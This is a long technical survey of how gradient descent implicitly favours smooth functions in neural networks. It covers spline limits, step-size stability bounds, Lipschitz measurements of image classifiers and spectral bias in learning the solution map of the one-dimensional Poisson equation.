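Gradient descent can favour smooth functions without any penalty term. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) proves this for very wide two-layer networks trained in small steps. With n hidden units and the usual random initial weights, the aᵢ and bᵢ change by only order 1/n during training. The kinks therefore hardly move, and almost all the learning happens in the output weights wᵢ. This makes the model nearly linear, so gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes from the initial weights.

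The squares make it cheaper to spread bending over many units. Suppose the slope must change by 1 near some τ, and all units have input weights of size 1. If one unit provides the whole change, the sum of squares is 1. If 100 units with kinks close together provide 0.01 each, it is only 0.01. The trained function therefore has many tiny kinks and looks like a smooth curve. Jin and Montúfar showed that it lies within order 1/√n of the function that fits the data and minimises

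∫ (f''(τ) − f₀''(τ))² / ζ(τ) dτ,

where f₀ is the untrained network. The function ζ is the density of kinks near τ, with kinks from units with large input weights counting for more. Bending is cheap where there are many kinks to share it. (The exact theorem first subtracts a suitable straight line from the data.)

If f₀ is zero and ζ is constant, the minimiser is the natural cubic spline, the classical smooth curve through a set of points. Certain uniform distributions of the initial weights make ζ constant. For the four points, the spline compares with the straight lines as follows.

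| | Straight lines | Natural cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| Integral of \|f''\| | 2 | 3 |
| Integral of (f'')² | infinite | 4 |
| Steepest slope | 1 | 1.17 |
| Range of values | 0 to 1 | −0.13 to 1.13 |
| Prediction at τ = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The spline has no kinks, but it overshoots on both sides of the gap and is steeper than necessary. Preferring little curvature is therefore not quite the same as preferring a low Lipschitz constant.

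When the true map is smooth, the spline has a clear advantage. In a lecture, Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Biases*, gives an error bound proportional to the fourth power of the spacing between training parameters. Halving the spacing divides this bound by 16, compared with 4 for straight lines. (Near the ends of the range, the true map's second derivative must also vanish at the end points, as that of the natural spline does.)

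The initial weights also affect the prediction. If the aᵢ and bᵢ come from standard normal distributions, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + τ²)², so bending is penalised 100 times as heavily at τ = 3 as at τ = 0. Minimising the integral for the four points with this ζ and f₀ = 0 gives a prediction of about 0.64 at τ = 1.5. If we shift the origin so that the same points lie at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the prediction in the middle returns to 0.5. The choice of zero on the parameter's scale affects the answer, as the unit of temperature did for the bookshelf. The formula penalises only departures from f₀, so bends in the untrained network also affect the result.

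Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, reached a similar result for networks with a random, fixed first layer, where only the output weights are trained. They also studied early stopping, which leaves the network close to a smoothing spline, a curve that minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty on curvature. In Jin and Montúfar's version, the penalty is inversely proportional to the number of training steps, so the learned function starts nearly straight and can bend more as training continues. This is one form of spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying parts of a target first.

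Several of these results extend to networks with more than one input. With constant ζ, Jin and Montúfar obtain a sum of cubed distances to the training points plus a linear function. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2023), in the second part of their paper, describe the trained function as a sum of smooth one-variable functions, one for each input direction. Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, generalise the minimal-cost formula using the Radon transform, which integrates a function over hyperplanes.

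### A limit set by the step size

The spline results require small steps. Larger steps limit bending through a different mechanism, whatever the initial weights. Near a minimum of the loss, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights overshoot further with every step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only at minima where the loss has curvature at most 20 in every direction.

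Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, translated this condition into a statement about f. At a minimum with zero training error, the curvature of the loss in a given direction is the average over the training data of the squared rate at which the outputs change. Changing c moves every output equally and contributes a curvature of 1. A bend in f requires units with large weights, and small changes to those weights move the outputs at all training parameters where the units are active. Mulayoff and colleagues proved that the largest curvature is at least 1 + 2∫|f''|g for every set of weights that represents f. Since it can be at most 2/η,

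∫ |f''(τ)| g(τ) dτ ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The weight function g depends only on the training parameters. The formula p² · r · √(1 + m²) gives one value for each side of a point x, where p is the fraction of all training parameters that lie on that side, r is their average distance from x and m is their average position. The smaller value is g(x), because a unit active on either side can make the same kink.

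For the four training parameters 0, 1, 2 and 3, g is about 0.28 at x = 1.5. At x = 2.9 it is about 0.02, because only the training parameter 3 lies to the right, at a distance of 0.1. A unit active only to the right of 2.9 can have very large weights while adding little curvature to the loss, since it affects only the output at 3, and only slightly. At x = 3 and beyond, g is zero because no training parameters lie to the right. The bound therefore limits bending in the middle of the data, becomes weak near the edges and does not restrict extrapolation.

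We can apply the bound to a ramp of slope s in the middle of the gap between 1 and 2. For slopes above about 1.2, its weighted integral is 0.56s. A step size of 0.5 therefore excludes ramps steeper than about 2.7, while a step size of 0.1 excludes only those steeper than 17. If the true map is a jump, a larger step size rules out the better approximations. (This version of the theorem requires that no kink coincide with a training parameter. Mulayoff and colleagues also prove a version that allows such kinks, with an extra term in the bound.)

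In one experiment, tripling the step size when training was already close to a minimum made the loss shoot up, because that minimum was too sharp for the larger steps. Gradient descent eventually settled at a different minimum with a visibly smoother function.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the assumption of zero training error. Its bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of the training loss. The bound also applies when training does not converge but the curvature stays at or just below 2/η, as it often does in practice.

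The bound prevents the network from fitting noise in the data. If n evenly spaced training values contain errors of typical size σ, neighbouring values differ by about σ over a distance of about 1/n. A function through all of them has slopes of order σn that change at nearly every point, so its integral of |f''| is of order σn². Gradient descent can settle at such a function only if the step size is as small as order 1/n². Qiao and colleagues proved that, away from the edges, the mean squared error falls almost as fast as n to the power −4/5. That rate is the best possible for functions with a bounded integral of |f''|, and no kernel method can match it, including very wide networks like those Jin and Montúfar studied. The proof assumes that the trained network fits the noisy data at least as well as the true function does. This held in their experiments over a wide range of step sizes, but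 gradient descent is not guaranteed to achieve it. If the steps are too large for the amount of bending in the true function, the network underfits.

The loss function also matters. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) derives a similar bound for classification, but its weight function counts only the training points where the network is still uncertain. The logistic loss is almost flat at points that the network classifies confidently, so those points do little to restrict bending.

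### Many inputs and neural shattering

The step size imposes little restriction near the edge of the data. With one input, that region contains only a small part of the data, but with many inputs, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out the consequences for data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A unit's kink is now a hyperplane, and if the unit is active only beyond distance t from the centre, the weight function is roughly (1 − t) to the power d + 2. With ten inputs and t = 0.9, the weight function is about 10⁻¹².

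Their worst-case functions consist of units that are active only on small caps at the surface of the ball. The step size permits many of these units because their total weighted bending is small. Roughly, a unit that rises to height 1 across a cap of thickness ε needs a slope of 1/ε, so its weighted bending is about ε^(d + 1). Each cap is about √ε wide, so the surface has room for about ε^(−(d − 1)/2) separate caps. With a unit on every cap, the total weighted bending is about ε^((d + 3)/2), which tends to zero as the caps get thinner. The function can therefore have bumps of height 1 all around the surface and still lie at a flat minimum.

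If ε is about n to the power −2/(d + 1), a typical cap contains about one of the n training points. One noisy value isn't enough to tell whether a cap has a bump, so any method will get a fixed share of the caps wrong. The caps fill a fixed share of a shell of thickness ε, so the mean squared error is also of order n to the power −2/(d + 1). Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove this lower bound rigorously for more than one input. They also prove that the gap between training and test error still shrinks for flat solutions, at least as fast as n to the power −1/(2d + 2), up to logarithmic factors.

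For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −1/4, whatever the number of inputs. Halving that bound takes 16 times as much data. Halving the lower bound for flat solutions takes about 45 times as much with ten inputs and about 1,400 times as much with twenty. The difference arises because a penalty on the weights charges the full price for a steep unit wherever its kink lies, while the step size charges almost nothing near the surface. With one input the two preferences looked almost the same, since both limited an integral of |f''|. (For general Lipschitz operators, the required number of samples can grow even faster.)

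Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten variables. With a step size of 0.9 and no penalty, each unit was active on at most about 10 per cent of the data but kept large weights. They call this "neural shattering", because the units' boundaries cut the data into small pieces. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and a penalty on large weights, the error was 0.055. The target was linear and therefore smooth, so the failure did not come from the true map.

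The edges of the input range also slow learning when there is only one input. Over the whole range, the worst-case error can't fall faster than n^(−1/2), whereas Qiao and colleagues obtained a rate of n^(−4/5) for the interior.

The severity of the problem depends on how the data are distributed. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved that if the data lie on a few m-dimensional balls within a larger space, the rate depends on m instead of the full number of inputs. So a problem with twenty parameters may be manageable if they vary together in only two or three independent ways. But if all the data lie on the surface of a sphere, a network can give each point its own cap of the sphere, fit every point exactly, including the noise, and still be flat enough for gradient descent to settle on it. Rescaling all input vectors to the same length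 puts them on such a sphere.

### A convex version of the problem

Benko, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Born Discrete, Made Smooth*, replace the list of hidden units in the usual training problem with a density over all possible values of the units' input weights. The objective is the squared error plus two penalties, one on the size of the density and one on how quickly it varies. This objective is convex and has exactly one minimiser, which they approximate by solving a system of linear equations. The minimising density has almost three continuous derivatives. A network with N units can match the squared error of a given density to within order 1/N.

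This adds a guarantee of stability that the minimal-cost formula lacks, since that formula can allow many functions for the same data. In the convex problem, a small change in the target function changes the density by at most a constant times the size of that change, divided by the strength of the size penalty. Benko and colleagues tested this on 50 noisy values of a function that jumps from −1 to 1, including one outlier. They fitted the data with and without penalties, and only the fit without them swung far from the data.

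The smoothness here comes from explicit penalties, and Benko and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly model stochastic gradient descent. They suggest that their minimiser may approximate what training finds in very wide networks, but do not prove it. Their method also covers only networks with one hidden layer, because with two the objective may no longer be convex.

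## Measured Lipschitz constants of deep networks

For deep networks, theorists have no general counterpart to the spline formulas. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that rigorous analysis still covers mostly simple settings. Researchers have instead trained deep networks, mainly image classifiers, and measured how steep they are.

A classifier outputs one score per class. Its steepness at an image is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change to that image, and its Lipschitz constant K is the largest steepness over all possible images. Nobody knows a fast way to compute K exactly for a large network. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) therefore uses the root-mean-square steepness over the training images, called the empirical Lipschitz constant. *Some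 Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the maximum over the training images, which is a lower bound on K. It also computes an upper bound by multiplying together the layers' largest stretch factors.

### Wider networks can be smoother

Both studies concern double descent, in which the test error falls as networks get larger, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The interpolation threshold is the smallest network size that can fit all the training data.

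Gamba and colleagues varied the number of feature maps in the first layer from 1 to 64 and widened the later layers in proportion. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with up to 20 per cent of the labels replaced at random. They used a fixed step size and no weight penalty or batch normalisation, so that nothing explicitly favoured smoothness. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent random labels, plain convolutional networks reached the threshold at width 14, and ResNets, whose connections can skip layers, at width 5. In every setting, the empirical Lipschitz constant rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, much like the test error. A convolutional network of width 64 was smoother than one of width 16, even though it has 1.6 million weights, about 16 times as many.

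The difference developed during training. Networks near the threshold took a long time to fit the last few labels and grew steeper throughout. Wide networks fitted the data quickly, and their steepness then almost levelled off. Most of their layers also ended closer to their initial weights in relative terms.

Khromov and Singh found the same peak in convolutional networks of widths 5 to 60, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes. They expected the threshold to fall between width 11 (47,795 weights) and width 12 (56,676), where the number of weights matches the number of images. The lower bound, the average steepness and the upper bound all rose until about that point and then fell. Networks trained on handwritten digits or with squared error behaved similarly.

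They also shuffled between 0 and 100 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels. At a fixed width, the lower bound rose with the share of shuffled labels, then fell once the network could no longer memorise them. If the labels are pure noise and the network cannot memorise them, the best prediction is the same for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. A low K can therefore mean that a network has failed to fit its data, in which case the error bound ε + (K + L)·|τ − τ₀| has a small K but a large ε.

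### How far the measurements can be trusted

For the 50-layer network ResNet50, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Multiplying the layers' stretch factors to get the upper bound assumes that each layer's most stretched direction feeds exactly into that of the next. Overestimating by a factor of 6.3 per layer is enough to produce this gap over 50 layers.

The lower bound seems much closer to the truth for ordinary inputs. In a small test with 45 points from three overlapping clusters in the plane, the steepest training point gave 136, a search over a million points gave 144, and the upper bound was 389. The network was steepest at the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close to them. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh averaged pairs of images from the 1,000 where the network was steepest. The network was steeper at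 these averaged images than at ordinary ones, but less than twice as steep.

Sampling can miss steep places, so it cannot give the upper bound on K that a guarantee requires. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that K can grow exponentially with depth in networks that rescale the values in each layer to a standard size. The proof shows only that weights with this effect exist, and the experiments chose weights layer by layer to produce the growth, so neither establishes whether training leads to such weights.

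Training makes networks considerably steeper. In networks with one hidden layer, trained on short signals that imitate handwritten digits, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold with 256 units and 40-fold with 65,536. For the smaller network, growth slowed after the early phase but continued, roughly as the number of epochs (passes through the data) to the power 0.46. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still describe how the constant evolves during training as an open problem. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models this evolution with random differential equations for the layer-product bound and derives unbounded growth near convergence.

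A comparison by Khromov and Singh bears on the claim that training keeps K near the minimum the data allow. After 50,000 epochs, a network's steepness reached 19.4 at one training point, but the largest slope between its outputs at any two training points was 8.8. By Kirszbraun's theorem, a function with Lipschitz constant 8.8 can take the same values at all the training points, so the network was at least 2.2 times as steep as its training outputs required. After 4,000 epochs the ratio had been 1.4. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that K can drift away from the minimum during long training.

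### Why a flat solution is smooth near the data

A weaker version of the step-size argument for one-variable ReLU networks applies to deep networks. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, so a small change to x has the same effect on the output as some small change to W. If small changes to the weights barely change the output, small changes to the input can't change it much either.

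To make this precise, consider a network with one output f. Let z = Wx + b be the result of the first layer before its activation function, and let v be the gradient of f with respect to z. By the chain rule,

gradient with respect to W = v xᵀ, which has size |v| · |x|,

gradient with respect to x = Wᵀv, which has size at most ‖W‖ · |v|,

where ‖W‖ is the largest stretch factor of W. Eliminating |v| gives

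|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W‖ / |x|) · |∇_W f|.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived a bound of this kind for the first layer and extended it to a neighbourhood of the training data. The same calculation works for any later layer if x stands for that layer's input, as Gamba and colleagues point out. Their version averages over the training data and includes the gradient with respect to all the weights:

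average of |∇ₓf|² ≤ (‖W‖² / x_min²) · average of |∇_θ f|²,

where θ stands for all the weights and x_min is the size of the smallest training input. For half the mean squared error at zero training error, the average on the right equals the total curvature of the loss, summed over all directions. Solutions with low total curvature are therefore smooth at the training points, provided that ‖W‖ is not too large. In the experiments, the curvature also peaked near the threshold.

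The inequality can be very loose even for a network with a single unit, such as f(τ) = 3·max(0, 2τ + 1), whose slope is 6 wherever the unit is active. With one training point at τ = 0.5, the inequality bounds the slope by 15.6. With the training point at τ = 0.01, the bound is 634, because the inequality divides by the size of the input. Using the gradient with respect to the offset b avoids this problem. That gradient equals v, so |∇ₓf| is at most ‖W‖ times its size, which gives the correct value of 6 here.

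A solution can be sharp without being steep. If we multiply the inner weights of this unit by 10 and divide the outer one by 10, the function stays the same, but the total curvature at τ = 0.5 rises from about 15 to about 400. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) extends the inequality to several outputs and uses the weights of all linear layers, which makes the bounds more stable as the weights change during training.

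With 50,000 training images, a network's steepness at one image could be 224 times the root-mean-square steepness over all of them. The step size η limits the curvature in each direction separately. If that limit is 20, as it is for η = 0.1, the total curvature can be 20 times the number of curved directions, and a network with one output can have as many curved directions as training points.

Gamba and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the general form of the logistic loss, so confident predictions again add little curvature. Confidence rose with width in their experiments, so part of the fall in curvature beyond the threshold may reflect confidence rather than smoothness. This ambiguity doesn't affect the fall in the empirical Lipschitz constant, because they measured it on the scores themselves.

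### Optimiser or architecture

If flat minima explain smoothness, much of it comes from the optimiser, but the architecture might favour simple functions however we choose the weights. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* using untrained networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, decomposed its outputs into waves, and used the average frequency to measure complexity.

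ReLU networks almost always represented low-frequency functions, regardless of their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Skip connections lowered complexity, multiplications between internal values raised it, and width had no effect.

These preferences largely survived training. One task was to classify lists of whole numbers by whether their sum, modulo 10, 7 or 4, fell in the lower half of the possible remainders. A smaller modulus makes the answer alternate faster. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three moduli but generalised only for modulus 10, while some networks with other activations, suitably scaled, learned all three. Teney and colleagues also built a network from waves in which every frequency was equally likely. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless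 on new data. When they started a ReLU network from weights that represented a complex function, training did not lead to a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture mattered more than the starting function. In Jin and Montúfar's theory of wide networks, by contrast, the bends of the untrained network persist.

The measurements of Khromov and Singh are consistent with this. Multiplying a function by 63 raises its Lipschitz constant 63-fold but leaves its average frequency unchanged, so a network can become much steeper and still vary slowly. The measurements also show that initial steepness is a poor guide to final steepness. Among small networks with two to five hidden layers, the deeper ones were less steep before training but steeper afterwards.

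A more direct test removes the optimiser. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so drawing settings at random until one fits should work about as well as gradient descent. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments against the hypothesis used at most 32 training examples and those supporting it used many more. They studied networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, using a random walk to estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for their base network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

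| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the architecture and the data already account for a good deal of the accuracy. Gradient descent added about 30 percentage points over random sampling on 30 images of digits and 13.5 points on 600. This advantage did not always shrink with more images. For a deeper network on digits, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Wider networks usually did better even under random sampling, so gradient descent may not be the only reason width helps. Pakman and colleagues measured the accuracy of small networks with binary weights and did not measure steepness.

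Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices takes the place of a network. They proved that drawing the weights at random generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and is then inferior to gradient descent, but generalises better as more matrices are multiplied together.

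Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, propose that the architecture gives simple functions a larger share of weight space, the random initial weights select a low-loss region with probability roughly proportional to its volume, and the optimiser determines where in that region training ends. They suggest that adaptive optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight, may partly undo this bias towards simple functions. Li and colleagues used Adam, an adaptive optimiser, for the learned proximal operator.

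Sung, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Step by Step*, proved a bound on K that depends on both the initial weights and the optimiser. Each layer's stretch factor is at most its initial value plus the total distance its weights move, and step sizes that shrink fast enough limit that distance. In their experiments, however, a constant step size gave similar smoothness, so the shrinking steps were not essential.

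Rudoler and colleagues isolate the effect of one part of training by comparing the actual weight updates with the gradient of the loss and fitting a penalty that explains the difference. Their method recovered known penalties and showed that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, acts like a penalty on squared weights that grows with the dropout rate. The fitted penalty describes a preference among weights, and we would still have to work out what it implies for steepness.

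### From images to a separate parameter

For a solution map, we need to know how steep the network is in τ between training parameters, but most of these studies measured steepness in the pixels of an image, at or near the training images. The main exception is a test by Gamba and colleagues on images of random noise, where the empirical Lipschitz constant stayed close to its value on the training images and peaked at the same width. This result is encouraging for K far from the data, but it gives no information about L, and random pixels are a poor substitute for a viscosity halfway between two training values.

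A learned operator often takes a position or a whole field as input along with the parameter τ. Its overall Lipschitz constant could fall from 10 to 5 while its Lipschitz constant in τ rises from 1 to 4, so the two need separate measurements. The constant in τ also depends on the unit of τ, so its measurement needs to state the scale of τ.

The targets also differ. A classifier can reduce its cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores, which also raises K, whereas the solutions in the training data fix the scale of a learned operator's output. Data from numerical solvers are usually far less noisy than labels that are 20 per cent random, so the peak at the threshold may be weaker or absent for a learned operator.

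The way τ enters the network could also change its implicit bias. A DeepONet multiplies the outputs of its branch and trunk networks, and Teney and colleagues found that multiplications inside random networks raise complexity, even with ReLU. They placed these multiplications within the hidden layers, so their result doesn't show how steeply a DeepONet varies with its parameter.

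## Learning the inverse of the Poisson equation

A Lipschitz constant describes a network at one point in training. Researchers can also study the order in which a network learns the parts of its target, and they can calculate much of that order for the one-dimensional Poisson equation. The solution map of this equation is linear, so it is as smooth in its parameter as a map can be. If a smooth solution map and a network biased towards smooth functions were enough, networks should learn this map easily.

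### Spectral bias and its usual explanation

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They called this tendency spectral bias and linked it to implicit regularisation, because gradient descent finds simple functions sooner than complicated ones. In another test, they added high-frequency noise to the training targets of a digit-recognition task. The validation error dipped early in training, when the network had fitted the true targets but not yet the noise.

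The usual explanation follows from a short calculation. Let e be the list of errors at the training points and J the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. If gradient descent takes small steps on half the sum of squared errors, the weights change at the rate −Jᵀe. The errors then change at the rate

de/dt = −K e, where K = J Jᵀ.

The matrix K is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two training points measures how much a step that corrects the error at one point also changes the output at the other. If a pattern of errors φ is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue r, so that Kφ = rφ, it shrinks as exp(−rt) while K stays constant.

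Two neighbouring training points show why the network takes longer to learn rapid variation. The network's gradients at these points are almost the same, so suppose that K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it. Equal errors at the two points shrink at the rate 1.99. If the errors instead have equal size but opposite signs, the error varies rapidly from one point to the next and shrinks at the rate 0.01, 199 times slower.

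When many training points cover an interval evenly, the eigenvectors are sine waves and r falls as the frequency rises. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, found that in a four-layer network, r was almost exactly proportional to 1/k², where k is the frequency. A wave of frequency 15 should then need 225 times as many iterations as a wave of frequency 1, but in training it needed 158 times as many. Stopping training early therefore favours slowly varying functions, as it did in the spline results.

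Duraisamy argues that this bias "aligns" with steady problems such as the Poisson equation. The solutions to these problems contain little rapid variation, so a network that learns the rapid part last loses little accuracy. Li and colleagues used almost the same word to describe their learned proximal operator.

### A string under random loads

The Poisson equation in one dimension is

−u″(x) = f(x), with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1.

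The Poisson equation describes the sag u of a taut string, fixed at both ends, under a load f. The parameter is the whole load, and the solution map takes the load to the sag. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) represents the string by 128 points, so the equation becomes Au = f with a fixed matrix A, and the solution map becomes multiplication by A⁻¹.

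A load shaped like sin(πkx), which has k half-waves, produces a sag of the same shape, smaller by a factor of about (πk)². A load with ten half-waves therefore causes about a hundredth of the sag of a single half-wave of the same strength. The Lipschitz constant of the map from load to sag is about 0.1.

For a learned operator, "rapid variation" can mean that the solution varies rapidly along the string or that it changes rapidly as the load changes. Only the first is possible here, because the map is linear in the load.

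Ainslie and colleagues built random loads by adding sine waves with independent random coefficients. In their "smooth" loads, the coefficient of the wave with k half-waves has variance 1/k⁴. In their "white" loads, every coefficient has variance 1. They trained five models to predict the sag:

- a diagonal model with 32 weights, each of which multiplies one sine wave, and zero output for the other 96 waves
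- a linear FNO, without activation functions
- a nonlinear FNO, with a smooth activation function
- a deep linear network, which multiplies the load by several trained matrices in turn
- a dense nonlinear network, which has the same layers as the deep linear network plus activation functions and offsets

Each of the 12,000 training steps used 512 new loads, about six million in total, so repeated training examples can't explain the remaining errors.

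### The data determine the order

For a model that consists of a single matrix M, we can work out the order of learning exactly. Let Δ = M − A⁻¹ be its error. The loss is half the average of |Δf|² over the training loads, and its gradient with respect to M is the average of Δffᵀ. This equals ΔΣ, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ, the covariance matrix of the loads. Gradient descent with small steps gives

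dΔ/dt = −ΔΣ.

Now take a direction q that is an eigenvector of Σ, so that Σq = σ²q. The number σ² is the variance of the training loads in that direction. Multiplying both sides by q gives

d(Δq)/dt = −σ² Δq, and hence Δ(t)q = exp(−σ²t) · Δ(0)q.

The rate depends only on the training data. The matrix A affects the error at the start but not how fast it shrinks.

White loads have the same variance in every direction, so the model learns all the sine waves at the same rate. For smooth loads, the error for one half-wave falls to 1 per cent of its initial value at t = 4.6. The error for ten half-waves takes 10,000 times as long to fall that far, and at t = 4.6 it has fallen by only 0.05 per cent. If M started at zero, the model would still predict almost no sag for a load with ten half-waves. This error would add very little to the training loss, because that wave has a typical amplitude of only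 0.01 in the smooth loads.

The table shows the results for the five models, which Ainslie and colleagues trained with Adam. For smooth loads, it gives the root-mean-square error in the sag if they reported it.

| Model | Smooth loads | White loads |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, 32 weights | Exact for 32 waves, misses 96 | Exact for 32 waves, misses 96 |
| Linear FNO | 0.000036 | Learns the map, apart from a small constant offset |
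| Deep linear network | 0.00026 | Exact to machine precision |
| Nonlinear FNO | 0.000033 | Stops improving early |
| Dense nonlinear network | 0.000042 | Stops improving early |

The deep linear network shows the effect of the training data most clearly. It learned the map to machine precision within about 4,000 steps when trained on white loads, but kept the largest error in the table when the loads were smooth and everything else was the same.

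The diagonal model also learned its 32 waves from smooth loads, although the 32nd has a variance of about one millionth. Adam probably made this possible. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, and each weight in the diagonal model belongs to a single wave, so the division largely cancels the differences in variance. The model's learning rate was also 200 times that of the other models. The formula with exp(−σ²t) holds for plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

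The equation can affect the order in which different frequencies of the error shrink if the update uses it. Weighted Jacobi iteration, a classical solver for the same problem, uses A in every step. Each step reduces the error in the upper half of the frequencies by at least a factor of three, while low-frequency error persists. Spectral bias would instead reduce the low-frequency error first.

A similar change occurs when the loss measures how badly the prediction violates the equation. For the diagonal model, an error in the kth weight then counts κ² times as much, where κ ≈ (πk)² is the factor by which A multiplies that wave. Under plain gradient descent, the rate becomes κ²σ². With smooth loads, the factors k⁴ and 1/k⁴ cancel, which leaves a rate of about π⁴ for every wave of moderate frequency, so the model would learn these waves at almost the same rate.

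In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared two losses on a single Poisson problem whose solution is a sum of three waves, with frequencies 1, 6 and 36. They used the same network, initial weights and training points for both. When the loss compared the prediction with the exact solution, the network learned the two slower waves first. When the loss measured how far the prediction violated the equation, the network learned the fastest wave first, and the error in the slowest remained large for all 3,000 epochs shown. In this second loss, an error in the fastest wave counts 36⁴ (about 1.7 million) times as much as an equal error in the slowest.

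### A flat error floor

The two nonlinear models stopped improving even on white loads, which vary equally in every direction, so the data can't be the only reason they learn slowly.

Another unexpected result was that the dense nonlinear network's error was about the same size for every wave except the lowest few. The true sag under smooth loads falls off as roughly 0.1/k⁴, so an error of 0.000042 overtakes it at about k = 7 and is about 16 times as large at k = 14. A plot of relative error against k therefore rises steeply and looks like spectral bias, even though the network was no slower to learn the rapid waves. Beyond the crossing point, the errors of all the waves reached their final level at almost the same training step.

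The kernel's eigenvectors explain the flat shape. In the linear FNO trained on smooth loads, each eigenvector is a single sine wave, so every wave has its own learning rate and the usual explanation holds. In the dense networks, each eigenvector spreads over many sine waves and is statistically indistinguishable from a random direction. An error pattern that shrinks slowly therefore leaves a similar amount of error in every wave.

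Coupling between training loads produces these slow patterns in the dense nonlinear network. All loads share the same weights, so a step that corrects the predicted sag for one load also changes the predictions for the others. Ainslie and colleagues removed this coupling in a calculation by giving each load its own copy of the weights. With the full kernel and white loads, 60 per cent of the squared error lay in patterns that shrank by less than 0.001 per cent per step, and without the coupling none of it did. The same happens in the example of two neighbouring points. If we set the off-diagonal entries of 0.99 to zero, both patterns shrink at the rate 1.

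For the nonlinear FNO, coupling was only part of the cause. When they removed the coupling, about half of the squared error was still in slow patterns, compared with 90 per cent for the full kernel. They computed these kernels over the final 100 training steps. Because the kernel changes during training, the analysis shows where the remaining error lies but doesn't predict the whole course of training.

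Whether such an error matters depends on how the prediction is used. An error of 0.000042 in the sag is tiny compared with a typical sag of 0.1 in the slowest wave. But recovering the load from the predicted sag requires multiplying by A. In the k = 50 wave, this turns the error into about 0.9, while the true load has a typical size of 0.0004.

Fluid simulations have a related problem, because small eddies carry little energy and so contribute little to the squared error. Oommen, Khodakarami and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models*, added a second network to the training, which learned to distinguish predictions from real images of a gas jet. This cut the error in the energy spectrum by a factor of 15, while the ordinary error rose from 0.054 to 0.066. The predicting network had the same architecture in both cases, so that architecture could produce the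 fine detail it left out under the squared-error loss.

### Parameters that hardly vary

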